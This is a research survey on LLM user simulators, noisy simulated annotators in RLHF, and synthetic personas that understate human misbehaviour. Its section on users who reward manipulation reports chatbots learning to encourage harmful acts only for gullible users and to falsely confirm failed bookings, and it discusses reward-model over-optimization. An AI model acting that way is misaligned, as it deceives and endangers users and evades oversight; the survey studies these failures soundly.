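Later experiments point in the same direction as this one, though not always as strongly. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller assistant with smaller simulators. The assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of WildBench's checklist items before training, 39.8 percent after training with a role-play simulator, and 40.6 percent after training with an ordinary fine-tuned one. Role-play thus achieved 93 percent of the fine-tuned simulator's gain, compared with 53 percent for role-play with a real opening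 message in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. The two studies used different models and calculated rewards differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people.

*MIMESIS* comes closer to testing difficult behavior because its simulator was taught 13 habits of real users, including hidden criteria, gradually changing demands and unhelpful answers to clarifying questions. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on each of nine simulators not used in training. But the two training simulators again differed in much more than these habits, and all the test users were simulated.

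### Judges who contradict themselves

Inconsistent human judgments can also change the result of training. In RLHF, the language model learns to score highly with a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The answers usually improve at first, but with too much optimization (*over-optimization*), the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while people like the answers less.

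An early simulation of this process reproduced over-optimization only after its designers added errors to the judgments. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models in place of paid annotators so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. One GPT-4 annotator with a fixed prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65 percent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 percent), but it was far more consistent than people. The researchers therefore made 13 simulated annotators from three models and various prompts, and reversed a quarter of their judgments at random.

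They then plotted how often each trained model's answers beat a reference model's as optimization continued. Whether the feedback came from humans or the noisy simulated annotators, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell. With the single, consistent GPT-4 annotator, it did not decline, so a developer would have concluded that much longer optimization was safe. That annotator also made one method, which generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, look much better than another, contrary to the human data.

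Random reversals don't change which answer is better on average. If a share $p$ of judgments favors the better answer and a share $\varepsilon$ is reversed, the new share is

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.25$, a preference of 80 to 20 becomes 65 to 35. The better answer still wins, but by half the margin, so it takes about four times as many comparisons to detect the preference. A reward model trained on limited data will fit some of the noise, and the language model can exploit the resulting errors.

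Dubois and colleagues tested the two sources of variety separately and found that the random reversals caused most of the decline. The decline appeared when they added reversals to a single annotator, but not when they used 13 annotators without reversals.

The choice of how much noise to add is less well supported. The researchers tried reversing 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of judgments, and chose 25 because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimization. They also measured how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 annotator, 0.26 for the 13 annotators without reversals, and 0.43 for the 13 with reversals. The simulated annotators with reversals were therefore less consistent than people. The experiment shows that inconsistency can cause the decline, but not that it accounts for all of the decline seen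 with human feedback.

Later simulations place the errors more carefully. People seldom confuse an excellent answer with a terrible one, but they often disagree about two similar answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore gives a simulated annotator this probability of choosing the better answer:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta r}}$$

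Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in quality and $\beta$ is how discerning the annotator is. With $\beta=1$, the annotator is right about 52 percent of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 95 percent when it is 3.

Real datasets seem to have this pattern too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is common in public preference data, that complicated or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorize the errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites estimates of more than 25 percent noise in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences. These estimates depend on what counts as an error, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers.

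### Users who reward manipulation

More data can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that are all in the same direction. If users regularly approve of flattery, more feedback only makes it easier for an assistant to learn to flatter them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chat models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Only some users, the gullible ones, gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

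A simulation with only discerning users would have hidden this during both training and testing. In training, encouraging harm would never have earned a good rating, so training would not have reinforced it. The developer might then conclude that training on user ratings is safe and use ratings from real people, some of whom are gullible. And if a developer tested an already manipulative chatbot only with discerning users, the chatbot would give them good advice and pass.

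Even a realistic mix of users can make the problem look negligible. If the chatbot encourages harm with 90 percent of gullible users and nobody else, and 2 percent of users are gullible, the overall rate is 1.8 percent. A test with 100 random users then has about a one in six chance of finding no case. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the chatbot trained with 2 percent gullible users scored no differently than it had before training.

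Some deception can fool even careful users. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. To expose this kind of deception, a simulation has to reproduce the limits on what users can see as well as how easily they believe things.

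Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback isn't representative of users, and they did no experiments with real people. The descriptions of the gullible users also contained fairly strong hints, although the researchers report that the exact wording didn't matter. The study is therefore good evidence that a small group can teach a model selective manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real feedback does so.

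El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related effect using simulated people who were not deliberately made gullible. They trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, who saw only the messages, not the facts behind them. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some increases were tiny. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that contained misrepresentations rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Others were substantial. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent for one model, though it fell for the other.

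Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), though El and Zou tested only one model and task this way. So what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. It is unclear whether the extra misrepresentations contributed, because so few pitches contained any.

### Should the final training signal contain human error?

The results from *AlpacaFarm* suggest reproducing human inconsistency when testing a training method and removing it when training the assistant that people will use. Dubois and colleagues had people compare answers from the models trained on different feedback with those of the reference model:

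| Feedback used in training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random reversals | 43% |

The noisy annotators were good for choosing between methods. The ranking of systems in simulation had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking. But the noisy annotators were useless as a source of training feedback, while the consistent annotator produced a clear improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the 13 annotators included models weaker than GPT-4.

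Human feedback still gave the best result, even though people contradict one another. Their judgments contain information about what people want, which GPT-4 reproduced only partly. A developer who removes every judgment that disagrees with a language model may throw out real preferences along with the mistakes.

The test has to match the method's eventual use. If a company will train its product on ratings from real users, the simulated ratings should contain the mistakes those users make, including those caused by gullibility. If the company will use a consistent automatic judge, random human errors would make the test less accurate, and the simulated ratings should reflect that judge's weaknesses instead. Either way, the final evaluation should be free of the errors under study. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) does this by training on simulated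 preferences that are unreliable for close choices, then scoring the outcome with the true reward.

Removing systematic errors from the training signal is harder than leaving out random reversals. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but it then learned to discourage people from traveling, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much.

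If a separate judge assigns the reward, a developer can keep difficult simulated users in training without letting their mistakes determine it. An impatient user may tell the assistant to guess and then approve of a wrong answer, but a judge given the user's goal can still mark the answer down. A judge with access to the booking system could also mark down an assistant that falsely confirms a booking.

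This becomes harder if one simulator does both jobs. The simulator that Naous and colleagues built writes the user's next message and rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, which cut training computation by more than half. To keep it realistic, the researchers limited its private reasoning to things a user could notice. The assistant trained on its ratings did slightly better on WildBench than those trained with a separate judge, but WildBench doesn't test for deception that users can't see. If the simulator played the customer in the booking example realistically, it would rate the lie highly.

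## Do synthetic personas understate how badly people behave?

Simulated customers help test or train something else, but social scientists study the behavior of synthetic personas for what it shows about people, so personas that are too honest or too kind give a false picture of society. Personas given only a short description usually seem to behave better than real people. But personas can also behave worse than real people, especially when researchers show the model a hostile person's writing.

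### What researchers use personas for

Some researchers give personas questionnaires to estimate what a population thinks. Others run experiments on personas. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a project that simulated 70 survey experiments. In a simulated society, personas interact with one another. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes artificial social networks on which researchers try out moderation rules and recommendation algorithms before anyone applies them to real users.

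The original aim was to reproduce people's attitudes, including the ugly ones. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of thousands of real survey respondents and had it answer as each of them. They called the result a *silicon sample*. They judged the model by its *algorithmic fidelity*, meaning how accurately its relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances mirror those in different human groups. They argued that a language model contains many biases, and that giving it the background of someone in a group brings out that group's bias. In one example, GPT-3 answered as a very liberal Democrat and described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. When 2,873 people judged such lists, they thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's.

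Silicon sampling also corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't typical of the population. If $V$ is an answer and $B$ a background, the share of people who give that answer is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

The researcher takes $P(B)$, the mix of backgrounds, from a representative survey and only $P(V\mid B)$ from the language model. This works if the model is right about each group. But if personas of every background admit to half as much tax evasion as real people of that background do, the total will also be half the real figure, whatever the mix.

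Personas can do well on ordinary questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that ranked 57 ideas for personal-care products by how much people wanted to buy them. It came within about 10 percent of the consistency that people show when they answer the same survey twice. But people have no reason to be ashamed of wanting a personal-care product, so this result gives little evidence of how well personas answer questions about cheating or prejudice.

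### Can chat models play bad people?

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well chat models play characters from fiction. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, contains 800 characters, 200 on each of four moral levels. The model gets a scene and a profile that lists traits such as "deceitful", along with an instruction to perform the role as an expert actor. Another language model then looks for anything in the performance that contradicts the profile and grades each contradiction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

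$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of those grades, $D_m$ is the worst single grade, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. These are the averages for 18 models:

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Almost three quarters of the decline occurs between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. This part is the most relevant to social science because ordinary people are often selfish but seldom villainous.

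The models lost the most points on negative traits and were especially bad at portraying manipulation, deceit and cruelty. In one scene, where a scheming queen was supposed to charm her way past a suspicious king, Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults and threats at each other. A chat model can therefore understate deceit and overstate open aggression in the same performance.

The gap between paragons and villains amounts to only about one extra minor contradiction per character, which lowers a score by 0.5 or 0.6 points. If villains spoke less than heroes, that could explain some of the gap, because four more turns earn a bonus of 0.6 points, although speaking less would also have given villains fewer chances to make a mistake.

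Even a large gap would be only indirect evidence about synthetic personas. Yi and colleagues measured whether a performance fits a profile that already describes the character as cruel or deceitful. A social scientist usually gives a persona an age, a job and a political party, and wants to know how often such a person would lie. A model could play Joffrey badly and still correctly predict how many shoppers would keep extra change a cashier gave them by mistake.

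### Rudeness on social media

Social media allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can set a simulated reply beside a real person's reply to the same message. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely downloadable models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A program trained to recognize the simulated replies was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even after the researchers tried several ways to make the replies more lifelike.

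Toxicity, meaning rude or hostile language, was among the most useful clues for telling simulated users from human ones on all three platforms. On X, the improved prompts made hashtags and emojis less useful as clues, but toxicity became more useful. These results don't show whether the simulated users were too rude or too polite, but a press report on the study, quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, says their replies were consistently less toxic than the human ones. Eight of the nine models were small, but the large one, with 70 billion parameters, was no more convincing.

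Another experiment found that the same models can understate or overstate toxicity, depending on what they are told about a user. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 real users of X who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election. About 5 percent of the users' own replies were toxic. The six models wrote few toxic replies when given only a user's political leaning. Toxicity rose when they were given the user's profile and 30 past tweets instead, and the two Google models exceeded the human rate.

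To check for exaggeration, Nudo and colleagues ranked each simulated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets the model had been given. Most models' replies tended to fall in the more toxic half, and those from Google's model were often at least as toxic as the worst of the 30. Ranking the person's real reply in the same way would be a useful control, since people may be ruder in a political argument than in their other tweets. The models also exaggerated things other than rudeness. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in one model's tweets as in real ones, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common.

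A simulation can also have too much misbehavior in one place and too little in another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated forum with Voat, a real one that resembled Reddit. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1:

| Average toxicity | Simulated forum | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | about 0.20 |
| Everything | 0.143 | 0.119 |

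The simulated users started conversations with far more hostility than real users did, but then answered one another too politely. The bottom row alone therefore makes them look slightly too hostile. A moderation rule that screens opening posts would look more useful in this simulation than it would have been on Voat.

Simulations may also link misbehavior too closely to personality. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), disagreeable personas wrote more toxic comments, as disagreeable people do, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.32 in the simulation and −0.18 in real data. Squaring these figures suggests that agreeableness explains roughly 10 percent of the variation in toxicity among personas and 3 percent among people. Warning disagreeable users would therefore look more effective in the simulation than it would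 be in reality, where agreeable people write a larger share of the toxic comments.

Critics still often complain that simulated societies have too little conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* cites two studies in which personas discussing contested topics drifted toward consensus, whereas real social networks are known for staying polarized.

### Generosity in economic games

Economists have long used games with real money to measure how selfish people are. In 2024, Mei and colleagues published the best-known comparison of language models with human players in such games. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that the models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median human player. Most of the human players were high school and university students, according to *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, an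 article by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, so the gap between the models and adults in general may be smaller or larger.

Yet the models scored as more humanlike than people on one of the study's measures. Mei and colleagues calculated how common each choice was among people. On average across the games, a randomly picked choice by a model was more common than a randomly picked choice by a person, because the measure gives higher scores to typical behavior and ignores variety.

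Suppose people are asked to divide $100 with a stranger, and 40 percent give nothing, 40 percent give half and 20 percent give a quarter. If we pick a person at random, the expected share of people who made the same choice is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. A model that always gives half scores 0.40, which is higher than the average person's score, even though the model never behaves selfishly. Mei and colleagues' models weren't this uniform, but their choices typically clustered around a single value, whereas human choices had several peaks.

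A model told to be selfish can act more selfishly than people do. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested models on the trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount grows, and the receiver decides how much to return. When told to be selfish, all the models returned much less than people did. When told to be unselfish, three of them returned between 37 and 50 percent in a single round, compared with 20 percent for people. A simulated population made of these two types could match the human average even if hardly any of its members behaved like a real person.

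The models may behave well partly because they recognize a famous game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses disguising the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between yellow and blue, so that the model is less likely to recall what game theory recommends, which people who take part in such experiments often don't know.

However, a player who keeps the whole $100 has broken no rule, so the game measures generosity rather than honesty. To measure cheating, economists often ask people to roll a die in private and pay them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether any particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of the group reports the best-paying number, some of them did. A language model can't roll a die or use the money, so at best it can predict what a person would report. An experimenter would have to compare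 that prediction with real reports before relying on it.

### What people admit to in surveys

Survey questions about shameful behavior are hard to use as a test, because people lie in surveys too. Suppose that 20 percent of taxpayers cheat, but only 8 percent admit it to an interviewer, and 3 percent of personas admit it. A researcher who adjusts the personas until 8 percent admit it has matched the survey but still missed more than half of the cheats. That adjustment would be right for predicting survey answers, but not for estimating how much tax people evade.

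*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that silicon samples often differ from real samples on sensitive questions because the models favor socially desirable answers. The bias grows when the prompt suggests that someone is judging the answers, as it does in people. So personas may both reproduce and exaggerate the human tendency to try to look good.

The most thorough comparison, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), matched simulated people with the real people they represented. Each real person had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, knowledge and preferences, and a language model given that person's answers acted as their *digital twin*. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness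 to share misinformation.

Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only 0.20. It was significantly lower on outcomes where one answer was clearly more socially desirable, and the twins seemed more likely than people to choose that answer. The twins also agreed more often that people are fair and can be trusted, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare. They made too few mistakes as well, tending to answer questions correctly even when their human counterparts didn't.

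The twins' averages had some value. For a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking 10 randomly chosen people. But adding more twins repeats the same error, so it doesn't improve accuracy the way surveying more people does.

For rare misbehavior, the twins' lack of variety may matter more than their average. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose that hostility toward a minority follows a bell curve and that only people at least two standard deviations above the average, or 2.3 percent, would harass someone. If the twins have the same average but only 60 percent of the human standard deviation, that threshold is 3.3 of their standard deviations above the average, and only 0.04 percent of them reach it. Harassers would be about 50 times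 rarer in the simulated population than in the real one, even though average hostility is the same in both.

Newer models haven't solved these problems. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results and did no better overall with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples made with GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones. Both comparisons cover opinions in general, so they don't show whether newer models understate misbehavior as much as older ones do.

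### A policy tested on citizens who comply too readily

The twins' greater willingness to pay taxes suggests how such data could mislead a government. In an invented example, a city plans to charge each household $100 a year for waste collection and trusts people to pay. For $10 per household, it could send inspectors, who would get half of the nonpayers to pay. The city tests both plans on personas, and 95 percent of them pay without inspections, but only 70 percent of its real residents would. The test would therefore show inspections raising $2.50 per household, less than they cost, when they would actually raise $15.

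| | Personas | Real residents |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without inspections | 95% | 70% |
| Revenue per household | $95 | $70 |
| Pay with inspections | 97.5% | 85% |
| Revenue per household after the cost of inspections | $87.50 | $75 |

In the simulation, the inspectors cost more than they bring in, so the city doesn't hire them. In reality, they would have raised an extra $5 per household. A city with 100,000 households would lose $500,000 a year by not hiring them, and its revenue would fall $2.5 million short of the budget.

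The error affects the choice because inspections work only on people who don't pay, and the simulation has too few of them. Overly compliant personas will make any kind of enforcement look less useful than it is.

The city can decide about inspections without a perfect simulation. If a share $c$ of households pays voluntarily, inspections bring in $50(1-c)$ dollars per household and cost $10, so they are worthwhile when $c$ is below 80 percent. Records of how many people pay similar charges, or a trial in one neighborhood, could probably show whether it is. The personas may still be useful for finding out why residents object to the charge or misunderstand the form.

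A user of such data should also choose the settings before seeing the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that can change how well a silicon sample matches people: the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how it answers on a scale. A city official who tries many combinations of these settings could find one in which nearly everybody pays.

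### Should a model of society be realistic at all?

Many modelers would object that a simulated society doesn't have to resemble a real one in such detail. They simplify on purpose, because a model as complicated as society would be just as hard to understand. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, apply this view to language models. Their example of a good model is one that Frank Bass proposed in 1969 to describe how a new product spreads. If $F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it in the next year is

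$$f(t)=[p+qF(t)]\,[1-F(t)]$$

Here $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other people. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.15$, 1 percent of people adopt the product in the first year, and 4.25 percent adopt it in the year after half the population has it. A researcher who raises $q$ and sees the product spread faster knows that the stronger influence of other people is the cause.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine building the same model with 100 personas, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. A step in the Bass model is a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so one chat has to represent a year of contact. The personas may spend that chat talking about the weather, so the modeler tells them to discuss the product and reach a decision within ten rounds. They also need a memory of earlier years, and Stony has to stay cautious without becoming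 impossible to persuade. Each fix makes the conversations less natural. The simulation produces a curve and a huge amount of text, but it has no $p$ or $q$ that a researcher could change to find out what caused the curve.

This is a thought experiment, and better engineering may solve some of the problems, such as memory. The lack of clear controls looks harder to fix. Designers have some control, since simulated forum users they labeled "moderately toxic" wrote more toxic posts. But nobody knows in advance how much hostility that label will produce, or what else it will change.

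Even a very simple model can include people who behave badly. The formula for the waste charge represents nonpayers with a single number, $1-c$. A researcher can try every value of $c$ and see that the decision changes at 80 percent. A thousand personas would supply only one value, which might be wrong, and readers would have to work it out from the transcripts. A simple model can also leave out misbehavior, as the Bass model leaves out advertisers who lie about the product, but anyone who reads the equation can see the omission.

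The objection is strongest when the purpose is to explain behavior. Zeng and colleagues rate language models as weak at explaining behavior, moderate at describing it and mixed at predicting it, and recommend the models for work in which the conversation itself matters, such as mock trials and practice negotiations. Misbehavior in these uses can't be reduced to a number. A law student who cross-examines simulated witnesses needs some of them to lie well, and deceit is one of the traits that chat models portrayed worst in Moral RolePlay.

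## Why do chat models portray people as better behaved than they are?

Yi and colleagues suspected that safety training makes language models bad at playing villains. But all 18 models they scored were finished chat models, so the scores can't show where the weakness came from. To make a chat model, developers collect and filter human text, train a base model to predict it, and then turn the base model into a helpful and harmless assistant in *post-training*. Each of these three stages could remove misbehavior, but the evidence is strongest for post-training.

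### Before the model becomes an assistant

Text from the internet probably underrepresents petty misbehavior and overrepresents the spectacular kind. A shopper who is given too much change and keeps it seldom writes about it, while a bank robbery can produce hundreds of news stories. Developers then filter the text, often removing pages with obscene or hateful language, which also removes some ordinary rudeness.

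The choice of training text can have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on favorable text about AI stayed better aligned than others after identical post-training. The experiment varied how the text portrayed AI, not people, so it is only indirect evidence that filtered text leads to well-behaved personas.

Learning to predict text doesn't in itself favor good conduct. If one in five replies to a certain kind of insult is another insult, the best prediction gives another insult a 20 percent probability. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of voices, which a detailed prompt can narrow to one speaker in one situation. Post-training replaces the mixture with the single voice of a helpful agent.

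### How rewards make misbehavior rare

In RLHF, the developer rewards replies that people approve of, but also penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a reply $y$ in the original model, $q(y)$ its probability in the new one, and $r(y)$ its reward. The aim is to maximize

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original, multiplied by $\beta$, a positive number that sets the price of change. At the best $q$, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, so $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ must be the same for every reply. Solving for $q(y)$ gives

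$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the original model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence that updates it.

Suppose that real people and the original model both misbehave in 20 percent of their replies. The odds of misbehavior are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If misbehavior scores 1 point lower than good behavior and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by $e^{-1/0.5}$, or about 0.135. The new odds are 0.034, so the model now misbehaves in about 3.3 percent of its replies, a sixth of the original share. With $\beta=2$ the share would be 13 percent, and with $\beta=0.25$ it would be less than half a percent.

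The same formula applies to mistakes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, have the same objective and differ only in the source of the reward. Rewarding correct answers makes errors rarer, just as rewarding courtesy makes insults rarer. But practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

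Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and a model that copies polite examples learns to be polite without any reward. In one family of models in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), this first step narrowed the range of stories the model wrote more than the later steps did. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which traces how models learn to depart from their assigned task without saying so, attributes 40 to 45 percent of that effect to supervised fine-tuning. The largest contribution came from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither paper concerns simulated people, but both suggest that changing only the reward would leave part of the bias in place.

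### Why asking the model to act as a person may not be enough

A prompt changes the starting point, $p$, but doesn't necessarily remove the reward. If the prompt describes someone who misbehaves 20 percent of the time, and training penalized misbehavior in role-play as much as elsewhere, the model will misbehave only 3.3 percent of the time. To get 20 percent, the researcher would need a prompt that makes the original model misbehave 65 percent of the time.

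Such a prompt describes a different person, who may also misbehave in situations where the real one wouldn't. That could be one reason why the models tested by Nudo and colleagues wrote too few toxic replies at first, but too many when shown a user's old tweets. But if the people who rated the answers had rewarded staying in character, the penalty could disappear in role-play and an accurate description would be enough.

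Instructing chat models to imitate people more realistically seems to help only partly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, told chat models to write like users by spreading each request over several messages, avoiding wordiness and making occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text gave the models' messages an average probability of 0 to 3 percent of being human, compared with 90 percent for real users' messages.

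In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o did better than the smaller model on three of six measures and worse on the other three. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their few comparisons support only the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user.

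Shapira and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with prompts when predicting people's choices in bargaining and negotiation. The base model still beat its post-trained version in 105 of 108 comparisons when the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when they told the models to be selfish.

### The same model before and after post-training

The largest comparison of this kind is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each person did next. Base models predicted behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Post-training lowered performance by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions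 and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step.

By the usual convention, those effects are small. They were largest in experiments on reasoning and language, where people make mistakes or follow rough rules of thumb. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training removes human error, but weaker evidence about dishonesty or malice. It also shows that further training doesn't in itself make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted behavior in new ones 0.28 standard deviations better than the model it started from.

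Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, found a more mixed result. They gave models questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests, and compared the predicted share of people choosing each answer with the real one. If $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the prediction and $U$ an equal share for every answer, the score is essentially

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

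where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and equal shares score 0.

Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered it where they were most divided. The gain turned into a loss at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76 to 24.

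This dividing line doesn't separate good conduct from bad. If 5 percent of people steal, nearly everyone does the same thing, so a question about stealing falls on the side where post-training usually helped. A model that estimated 1 percent would still score 91, although it would have underestimated the share of thieves by four fifths.

A questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit, provides more direct evidence. The five best models all scored below 0 on it, so assuming that equal shares of people chose each answer would have been more accurate. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that post-training caused the low scores, because all five models had been through post-training and they also scored below 0 at predicting how funny people find jokes.

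On average, post-training improved the SimBench score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues estimate that less varied predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points, while other effects, probably better instruction-following, raised it by 6.46. Some of that gain may come from how they obtained the predictions. They took a base model's answer from its next-token probabilities, but asked a post-trained model to state percentages. When they used token probabilities for the post-trained models too, those models scored much lower, often below 0.

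A chat model may therefore estimate roughly how many people would cheat, yet cheat far less often when it simulates them one at a time. This could also explain why SimBench found that post-training helped on average, while Binz and colleagues, who used token probabilities throughout, found that it hurt.

Base models don't always predict what people write better than chat models do. Moon and colleagues report that post-training typically raises a model's perplexity on Reddit conversations by 50 to 100 percent. (Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the words people wrote.) But Naous and colleagues found the opposite on users' messages to ChatGPT. Given a summary of what the user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 and the chat version 21.4, perhaps because the chat version was familiar with such conversations. After the researchers fine-tuned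 both kinds of model on users' messages, those that started as base models did better.

In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the simulated social media users that were hardest to detect also came from models without instruction tuning. But toxicity helped to detect users from nearly all nine models, so these must have included some of the untuned ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of the users. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more detail a language model adds to a persona, the more positive the description becomes, with much about family and community and little about hardship. A chat model that writes the personas could therefore sanitize a simulation even if a base model plays every user.

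### Rival explanations

*Missing context* clearly makes simulations less accurate. Moon and colleagues had base models play a game in which each player divides money with a stranger, and measured how much more the players gave to supporters of their own party. These are the results for Qwen-2.5 72B in one of the experiments they reproduced:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Real players | 0.66 | 0.65 |
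| Model given demographic details | 1.66 | 0.26 |
| Model given a long life story | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Adding the life story produced one of the clearest improvements, though life stories helped less in some other experiments. Without the life story, the model exaggerated the Democrats' favoritism and understated the Republicans'. Missing context can explain such errors, but it doesn't explain why chat models so often portray people as better behaved than they are.

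The lack of real stakes can't fully explain why chat models portray people as too generous. It would explain why models err toward generosity when they divide money themselves, since they have none to lose. But in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 was asked to predict how much other people would give, and it still overestimated the amount.

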